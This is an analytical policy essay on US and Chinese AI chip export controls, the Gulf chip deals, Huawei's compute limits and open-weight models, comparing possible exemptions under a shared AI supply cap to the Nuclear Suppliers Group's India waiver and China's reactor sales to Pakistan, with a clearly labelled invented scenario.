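The framework also required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they are needed to run a copy of it. The framework did not restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download, and it put no new limits on using closed models over the internet.

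Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule. On 13 May, after protests from industry and American partners, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The administration formally rescinded most of the rule, including the control on model weights, only on 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

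### Agreements with the Gulf states

After dropping the tiers, the administration dealt with favoured partners one at a time. It reached an AI agreement with the UAE in May 2025 and one with Saudi Arabia in November. That month it also allowed G42, a UAE company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but gave no details. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) recommended publicising the requirements as part of a clear roadmap for chip exports to the Gulf.

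The two allowances were identical, which suggests that American officials wanted to avoid favouring one Gulf partner over the other. In July 2026, however, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) favoured the UAE by moving it into a group of countries that consists mostly of close American allies. The Emirati government can now import advanced AI chips without a licence. So can G42, its affiliate Core42, and listed American companies operating in the country, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Other buyers in the UAE still need licences.

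The UAE's new status under US export controls is the nearest American counterpart in AI to the Indian waiver. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reported that the UAE is the only country in its new group that belongs to none of the multilateral export control regimes, and that Israel and Saudi Arabia are not in the group. The United States thus gave the UAE a status normally reserved for regime members, much as the NSG had allowed India trade normally reserved for states with full-scope safeguards. Saudi Arabia now has its own grounds to ask for equal treatment, but it would have to ask the United States.

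The UAE's conditions are very different from India's. India promised to open certain plants to international inspectors, whereas G42 and Core42 have to become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again for approval. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), the UAE also reaffirmed its commitment to match its AI investments at home with investments in American data centres. No international body like the IAEA checks where the chips go. The United States, whose companies profit from the sales, does the checking itself and has an export control officer in the UAE to help guard against diversion.

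The July rule gives several reasons for the upgrade: the UAE helped the United States during its strikes on Iran in 2026, it is America's largest trading partner in the Middle East, and its investments in the United States exceed $1 trillion. Senator Elizabeth Warren suspected a worse reason, and Freifeld quotes her as saying that the Emirati royal behind G42 had secretly bought 49 percent of a Trump family cryptocurrency company. She also pointed to concerns that G42 might pass sensitive technology to China. Earlier licences for G42 had caused disputes inside the administration because the company could serve Chinese customers. A former Commerce official told Freifeld that the new rule rules out that debate.

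### The rules since November 2026

In November 2026 the Trump administration introduced a rule requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, none of which it had singled out for favour. According to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had found a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers there would divert chips elsewhere. Companies with American headquarters are exempt, so an American cloud company can equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one.

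The other main change concerns remote access. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that since 2009 the bureau had not treated selling computing power over the internet as an export. A Chinese company that could not import Nvidia chips could rent them in another country. Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another embargoed country.

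The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, scores a little under 16,000, so about 760 reach the threshold. Data centres that share work through a network count as one. The rule also applies if an operator starts serving such customers after the chips have arrived. Data centres that already served them have 90 days to get a licence.

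The table combines these rules with those of the preceding months.

| Buyer | Licence for advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| Buyers in China, Macau and other embargoed countries | Required. For China and Macau, officials consider Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips case by case |
| Companies with headquarters in those places, wherever they operate | Required |
| Buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Required since November 2026, except for qualifying American companies |
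| Buyers in Saudi Arabia | Required. Humain has approval for up to 35,000 GB300s |
| The UAE government, G42, Core42 and listed American companies in the UAE | Not required |
| Other buyers in the UAE | Required |
| Buyers in most allied countries | Not required, unless the chips will provide significant compute to companies from embargoed countries |

Exporters had been unsure whether the second row still applied after the withdrawal of the diffusion rule, until the bureau confirmed in May 2026 that it did (Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026)).

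The exemption in the first row is the most unusual because the United States relaxed its rule for its rival. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* ended the presumption that the bureau would refuse H200 exports to China. A similar exemption is hard to imagine in nuclear trade, because the NSG's main rule never restricted sales to China, a recognised nuclear-weapon state. China is the main target of the American chip rules as well as the competing patron.

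### What China has to sell

Huawei sells AI chips and can build whole data centres around them, but it makes few chips compared with Nvidia. Its own site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI sites. *Huawei Horinger* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates the site's capacity as equal to about 81,000 H100s, at a cost of $6.4 billion. In a separate analysis that November, Epoch AI put this at about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which would then have the equivalent of more than 1.1 million H100s.

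To match the American approval for G42, just one company in one Gulf state, China would have had to give up computing power equivalent to one of its own largest sites. If a GB300 does roughly two and a half times the work of an H100, that approval was equivalent to some 85,000 H100s, slightly more than everything at Horinger, one of China's largest sites.

The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and will have 11 times as much in 2028 as Chinese factories produce more. Nvidia also gets more computing out of each gigabyte, nearly 3 times as much as Huawei in 2026 and 9 times in 2028. Multiplied together, these figures put Nvidia's total computing output at about 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and 100 times in 2028, as improvements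 in Nvidia's chips offset much of Huawei's progress in memory.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* similarly argues that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output. These are forecasts about a secretive company, and Huawei might find a way around the shortage, but the workaround would have to be very large. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, its output would still be about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

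Reactor sales to Pakistan took almost nothing from China's own nuclear programme, but each Huawei chip sold abroad leaves one fewer for Chinese companies, whose demand already exceeds supply. The chips are also harder to use than Western ones. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes their software as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips when they can get them. Foreign buyers with a choice would presumably prefer them too.

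China could still supply small clients. A tenth of Horinger's capacity would be about 8,000 H100-equivalents, which is more than ten times the American threshold for "significant" compute. For many countries, that would be a large national data centre. China did much the same with reactors, selling Pakistan small units before it could export large ones.

The United States could also enlarge China's capacity by selling it more chips. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, if American companies sold China three million H200s in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. It could use some of that power to build data centres abroad that compete with American ones. An H200 has about the same processing speed as an H100, so three million would equal about 37 Horingers. Even if China kept all the American chips at home, it could export more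 of Huawei's.

### Models that anyone can copy

China's position is much stronger in models than in chips. Chinese companies publish many of the leading open-weight models, which any government or company can download and run without asking China, the United States or the developer. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, by Hugging Face, whose website hosts many such models, describes their growing adoption and reports that Chinese-made chips have begun to run popular ones. It suggests that the centre of AI development could shift from the United States to China.

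A model needs chips to run on, and for most countries the best available chips are American. Running a model for a modest number of users takes far less compute than training one, so a country that could never train a leading model can still use one, though serving its whole population would take much more compute. In guidance issued in May 2025, the United States tried to exploit this dependence by warning of penalties for letting American chips train or run Chinese models, as Snyder notes. Enforcing this across thousands of data centres would be very hard, because the operator of a rented server often doesn't know which model a customer is running.

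Open-weight models reduce what a country loses if the United States refuses it chips or access to a closed model. But as favours they are a poor substitute for exemptions, because everyone can download the same model, including the recipient's enemies, and the developer cannot withdraw it if the recipient misbehaves. A patron gains influence from things it can give to one partner and later withhold, such as reactor fuel, spare parts or the next generation of chips. China could still build influence around a free model by adding engineers, training and loans, which it could offer to some countries and not others.

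The United States can offer access to closed models over the internet, which American developers can cut off at any time. This makes closed models better than open weights for rewarding a partner, but less attractive to a government that worries about losing access.

### Does a favour from one side bring an answer from the other?

American officials mostly justify their generosity with chips by citing competition with China in general. In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order creating a programme to export "full-stack" American AI packages of chips, data centres, models and applications. Consortia of companies propose the packages, and the government can help with financing. One stated aim was to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. The Middle East Institute similarly defends the Gulf deals by arguing that the United States needs data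 centres in partner countries to build more total compute than China.

Three days after Trump's order, the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world AI cooperation organisation at a conference in Shanghai. He warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and offered to share Chinese experience and products, especially with developing countries. His warning resembles Pakistan's complaint about discrimination, but Li did not ask that any particular country receive what an American partner had received. The organisation he proposed would promote cooperation, not license exports.

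An episode in Malaysia came closer to one patron responding to the other. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project that would use Huawei's Ascend chips, and her office withdrew the statement a day later. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said the announcement showed that the administration had dropped the diffusion rule just in time. He was citing a Chinese sale to justify easier American exports, but the administration had already announced that change a week earlier. China had defended an earlier decision in much the same way in 2010, when it told Hibbs that India's waiver helped to justify reactors it had promised in 2008.

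Sacks's argument also reverses the one about exemptions. In the nuclear case, critics feared that an American favour to India would lead China to do the same for Pakistan. In AI, American officials fear that refusing a partner will send it to China. Both can be true, because China had joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose rule restricted reactor sales to Pakistan, and the Indian waiver made that rule easier to ignore. No such rule restricts Huawei's sales to Malaysia, so an American exemption can affect those sales only by changing how much Malaysia wants Chinese chips.

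A US exemption can make the country that receives it less likely to buy Chinese chips, and its neighbours more likely to. The UAE has less reason to buy from Huawei now that it can import Nvidia's chips freely, and doing so would put its new status at risk. A neighbour without that status might turn to China instead, or use a Chinese offer to bargain with the United States. Huawei is short of chips, so a threat to switch to it should be fairly weak from a country that wants a site the size of G42's, and more credible from one that wants a few thousand chips.

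The licence requirement of November 2026 will test the fear of driving partners to China. Until then, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil could buy American chips freely, and none of them is under an American embargo. If the fear is well founded, some of them will probably start buying large quantities of chips from Huawei. If Huawei can't deliver, they are more likely to ask the United States for the terms it gave the UAE.

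## How matching exemptions could unfold under a shared AI rule

The United States and China have not agreed to a common limit on the chips they supply, so neither can yet make an exception to one for a partner. Several efforts in late 2026 could lead to such a limit, but so far they commit governments to little more than talking.

### What the current efforts commit anyone to

After a summit in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, using President Trump's preferred name for AI, and a communication channel for serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. The two governments published separate texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On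 AI* (2026). Both provide for the channel and an exchange of views on risks and benefits, but neither quoted passage limits what the two countries may build or supply. The American text puts the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese one "in November 2026". That difference has no practical effect, but a one-word difference in a binding rule could matter a great deal.

Trump met Xi Jinping, China's president, again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). He also opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed that humans should always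 be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how that would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

Ng (2026) wrote in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over AI chips and export controls stayed open. Trump's rejection of global regulation does not rule out a bilateral limit on chip supplies, but such a limit does not seem close.

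On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for agreement within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He can propose a framework but cannot oblige any state to join one.

Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, made more detailed proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), a plan for slowing the development of the most advanced models. AI companies would give outside evaluators much the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access, but the rest of the plan depends on other companies and on governments.

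Two months later, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined American legislation that would include risk assessments, outside testing and speed limits on AI that improves itself. Amodei opposes a pause and wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

These proposals concern what AI companies may build and would not cap what a government may supply to its partners, but limits at home could lead to such a cap. If the United States and China agreed to slow the training of new models, each would worry that the other might move the work to a friendly country's data centre. They could prevent this by limiting exports to partners, but they would then have to decide which existing deals to exempt.

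### What AI proposals take from the nuclear rules

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium and cites the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) as an example of countries coordinating controls on such materials.

Belfield (2025) develops the comparison furthest in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. His "Secure Chips Agreement" would bar members from exporting large quantities of the best chips to any country that an international AI agency had not found compliant with its safeguards. He argues that chips are easier to control than nuclear goods. Each dual-use item on the NSG's list has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies.

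Belfield names three dangers: smuggling, resentment of a two-class system, and tension with China. He expects that large importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia "could chafe" at limits. He does not list exemptions that members win for their own partners, although these weakened the NSG's full-scope rule more than smuggling did. He also thinks the international agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China, which would leave China as free as it is now to supply anyone.

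The draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would let countries keep their existing chips but restrict large training runs and track the hardware. In effect, this grandfathers possession of the chips, whereas the NSG's clause on older agreements lets supply continue. The drafters concede that a country with chips already in place could break out quickly, while one that had to rebuild its infrastructure might need a decade or more. They also say that the political will for such an agreement does not exist today.

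Finke (2026) writes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that how an agreement ends has received less attention than what it restricts. He surveyed the exit terms of arms control and environmental treaties, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty but not the NSG's guidelines. The Indian waiver is the best-documented exemption from a supply rule that rival powers share, but it seems to have played no part in this work so far.

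### A hypothetical sequence

The following example is invented. Two patrons, A and B, belong to a group of chip suppliers that decides by consensus. In January 2028 the group adopts a cap under which no member may supply any one partner with more computing power than 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips provide. The unit has a precedent in the American rule of January 2025, which would have let Indian companies with a special authorisation deploy up to 100,000 H100-equivalents in 2025 and 270,000 by 2026, according to the Takshashila Institution's *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000* (2025).

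**January 2028.** The cap does not apply to "agreements drawn up before" its adoption, and the group does not define "agreements". In 2026, B signed a framework agreement with its partner to cooperate on data centres. The agreement has no end date or quantity, and B's companies have built a site with 60,000 H100s under it. B tells the group about the site in confidence and says it plans no others. B's position is modelled on China's when it joined the NSG in 2004. China had a general agreement from 1986, a vague clause to rely on, and a private list of commitments that other governments later remembered differently.

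In March 2029, A asks the group for an exemption to supply its own partner with a data centre of 300,000 H100-equivalents, and spends months lobbying for it. B proposes wording that would let "other partners" apply too, but almost everyone rejects it. B then lets the exemption pass, because blocking it would mean an open quarrel with A. These events are modelled on the Vienna meeting of September 2008, including China's failed amendment.

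**May 2029.** B announces that it will expand its partner's site to 240,000 H100-equivalents. It tells A that the 2026 framework covers the work, and tells its partner that the partner deserves what A's partner received. B does not ask for an exemption, because asking would concede that it needs one. China likewise answered the United States with a legal argument about Chashma-3 and 4 in October 2008, expressed sympathy to Pakistan, and never sought a waiver.

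The following year, A says the expansion goes beyond what B disclosed in 2028 and asks to see the framework agreement. B replies that all its exports follow the rules. A could restrict trade with B, but it needs B's cooperation on AI incidents, and its own exemption makes its protest look selective. The United States was in this position at the NSG meetings of 2010 and 2011. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues more broadly that the India deal made it harder for the United States to be strict with other countries in nuclear diplomacy.

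**2031.** B's companies contract for a second, larger site and cite the same framework. Nobody mentions A's exemption anymore, because B can cite its own earlier expansion as precedent. The two large reactors at Karachi followed Chashma-3 and 4 in much the same way.

Whether B broke the cap in 2029 depends on how the group interprets the clause. Unlike the NSG's clause, a numerical limit also raises the question of whether exempt chips count towards the total.

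| Reading of the clause | Most that B may supply to its partner (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| It covers the original contract, and those chips count towards the cap | 100,000 |
| It covers the original contract, and those chips do not count | 160,000 |
| It covers anything done under the 2026 framework | No limit |

Only the last reading permits 240,000. And as with Pakistan, the order of events would not prove that A's exemption caused the expansion.

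### Where the analogy weakens

Chashma-3 took about five years to build, which gave other governments several annual meetings to object at. Data centres can be built much faster. Finke, citing Epoch AI, reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest planned for a one-gigawatt site would take twelve. B's expansion could therefore be running before the group next met.

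Speed also reduces the incentive to wait. China lost little by holding back its reactors from 2006 to 2008, but a two-year delay in AI could set B's partner back a generation of chips or more, so B is less likely to hold back while A's request is pending. A breach involving chips would be quicker to commit than one involving reactors, but it would also lose its value sooner, because chips go out of date within a few years while a reactor runs for decades. Belfield notes that this makes chips hard to stockpile, so a partner that depends on a continuing supply would be vulnerable if other suppliers cut it off.

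Remote access is a more serious problem for the analogy. Pakistan needed reactors on its own territory, or at least within reach of its grid, but a company can rent computing power from another continent. B could keep to the cap on delivered chips and let its partner use 140,000 H100-equivalents in B's own data centres, without relying on an old agreement or an exemption. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has recommended that the US government make American-operated cloud services eligible for its AI export promotion programme. To cover all of the trade, a cap would have to include such services, which would require suppliers to report who uses their machines and how much.

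Patrons can also share trained models instead of chips, as B would if it trained a model at home and published it. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* reports that many users of Chinese open models are Western companies running them on American chips, so models already spread separately from the hardware. This makes an exemption less useful to a partner that only wants to use good models, though one that wants to train its own still needs the chips.

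The suppliers also differ. A Chinese state company built the reactors in Pakistan, and China's government could speak for it. Private companies sell most American chips and cloud services. They also make up the consortia in the US programme for exporting AI packages, which must exclude Chinese companies and technology, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2026). Such companies constantly sign, amend and extend contracts, often without telling their governments, and any of those contracts might count as an older "agreement". B's framework was a single document between two governments, whereas a clause protecting private contracts could cover thousands of them.

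The concentration of the AI hardware industry, however, could make exemptions harder to use. Australia and Japan had their own policies against nuclear supply to countries without full-scope safeguards, and the Carnegie Endowment pointed out in 2008 that some governments might keep their embargoes on India despite the waiver. India could buy uranium elsewhere. But if Taiwan or the Netherlands refused to help with an exempted data centre, A might find no substitute for the missing chips or machinery. A few producing countries could therefore restrain both patrons, unless B had built its own supply chain.

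Upgrades make it unclear what the clause exempted. Exempting lifetime fuel for Chashma-1 and 2 was fairly safe because refuelling a 325-megawatt reactor does not raise its capacity, whereas replacing a data centre's chips can. Suppose that B's contract for 60,000 H100s includes replacements, and that each replacement has two and a half times the performance of an H100, roughly the gain from Nvidia's GB300. B could describe each round of replacements as maintenance. The first round would bring the site to 150,000 H100-equivalents, 50% above the cap, without adding a rack. A second round with the same gain would bring it to 375,000, more than the data centre for which A had to seek an exemption.

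Finally, AI has no inspectorate like the IAEA, whose inspections of the Chinese reactors in Pakistan made the disputed sales easier for other governments to tolerate. In the hypothetical, A and B would each monitor their own partner, and neither would have much reason to trust the other's findings. The United States already checks its own chip exports this way. A commentary from Fudan University describes the detailed customer checks that US guidance requires. It also describes bills in Congress that would require controlled chips to have location verification.

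An international agency would take time to build. Belfield points out that the IAEA's model agreement for comprehensive inspections came thirteen years after the agency's founding. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also finds that the proposals depend on tools that are not yet good enough for the purpose, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof of what a training run did. The United States and the Soviet Union checked their early arms agreements with satellites and other intelligence. Governments could use the same methods to detect large data centres, which are hard to hide, but satellite images cannot show whose model is running inside.

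### Designing the exemption clause

Requiring members to complete a **public register of existing contracts** when they join would address the weakest point of the NSG's arrangement with China. If China had published its commitments to Pakistan in 2004, other governments could have checked whether Chashma-3 and 4 were among them. Belfield thinks a registry of chips could start with reports from only six companies, including Nvidia and its manufacturer, TSMC. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would have owners register where their chips are and update the entry at each sale. Both registries would record only delivered chips, so the group would need a separate list of commitments not yet fulfilled.

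Companies would resist the register because contracts reveal prices and plans. The American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s for fear of losing trade secrets. The register could omit prices and still list the buyer, site and maximum capacity. It would be harder to stop suppliers from rushing to sign contracts before the deadline, as Chinese companies did with Chashma-2 weeks before China's admission. The group could set the cut-off at the day negotiations began, but this would also exclude some late contracts signed in good faith.

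A **definition of "contract"** would prevent the dispute over frameworks. For instance, the clause could exempt only chips that meet three conditions:

- The buyer and supplier signed a binding contract before the cut-off date.
- The register lists that contract, with its site and maximum capacity.
- The supplier delivers the chips within twelve months of the cap.

Under the clause, exempt chips would also count towards the cap, and replacements would count at their own, higher capacity. B's partner could then keep its 60,000 H100s and receive another 40,000. Replacing all the original chips with ones two and a half times as powerful would exceed the cap, as would the expansion to 240,000.

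Governments may leave a term vague because they could not agree otherwise, as NSG members perhaps did with "agreements or contracts". A similar bargain is likely in AI. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal on pacing that keeps it permanently in second place. If they are right, a strict clause that froze the American lead could keep China out of the group. But a vague clause only postpones the argument until one side has a data centre to defend. It would be better to give China a higher cap openly than to leave a term undefined that China could use to claim one.

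**Expiry dates** would keep exemptions from becoming permanent. Neither the 1986 agreement between China and Pakistan nor India's waiver has an end date. If an exemption lapsed after three years, renewing it would require consensus, so the beneficiary's patron, rather than the exemption's opponents, would have to persuade the other members. Three years is also a reasonable estimate of how long a generation of chips lasts.

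Patrons would dislike this because B could threaten to block A's renewal. A partner might also refuse to spend billions on a site that could lose its supply, or might fill it with chips just before the deadline. Finke sees similar drawbacks in a fixed end date for a whole agreement, because developers could prepare to speed up afterwards and lobbyists would know when to press. He still recommends an initial term of five years, with a possible two-year extension, and would allow withdrawal on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. For a single exemption, the group could reduce the risk to investors by stopping only new deliveries after expiry and letting installed chips stay.

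The rule could use general criteria instead of exemptions for named countries, as the 2011 Carnegie proposal would have done for nuclear trade. Any partner that accepted inspection, prevented smuggling and secured its data centres could then exceed the cap. B would have no grounds to complain if its partner could qualify on the same terms as A's partner.

But the patrons would write the criteria with their own partners in mind, and any criteria both accepted might be very loose. Criteria could also exempt many partners. A's exemption in the hypothetical adds 200,000 H100-equivalents above the cap. If twenty partners qualified for the same treatment, they would add 4 million, and the cap would no longer limit much. A single limit on the combined total for all qualifying partners would solve that problem, though A and B would then have to agree on how to divide it.

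The remaining remedy is a body that can settle disputes over how to read the rule, which the NSG has never had. A panel could read B's framework agreement in confidence and say whether it covered the expansion. Neither Washington nor Beijing seems likely to accept binding rulings on its exports, least of all while an American president opposes global AI rules. Leaving these disputes to all the members would help little. *Governing dual-use technologies (2024)* finds that bodies that rely on consensus, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement on arms and dual-use exports, are prone to gridlock. But the Carnegie Endowment noted in 2017 that consensus, together with specific guidelines, can deter members from weakening what they have already agreed. The group might therefore keep consensus for changing the rule and have a small panel interpret it.

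The panel's opinions could be advisory. Finke expects reputational damage to be the main penalty for breaking an AI agreement when the parties cannot shut down each other's chips, and a published opinion would increase that damage. China would have had a harder time describing the Karachi reactors as an old commitment if a panel had already read the 2003 agreement and disagreed.

Even an advisory panel would have to work fast, because a four-month project could be finished before a slow panel had heard both sides. Suppliers could agree to hold disputed deliveries during the review, but that would tempt A to dispute every sale B made. The review would therefore need a short limit, perhaps sixty days, after which B could deliver if the panel had not given its opinion.
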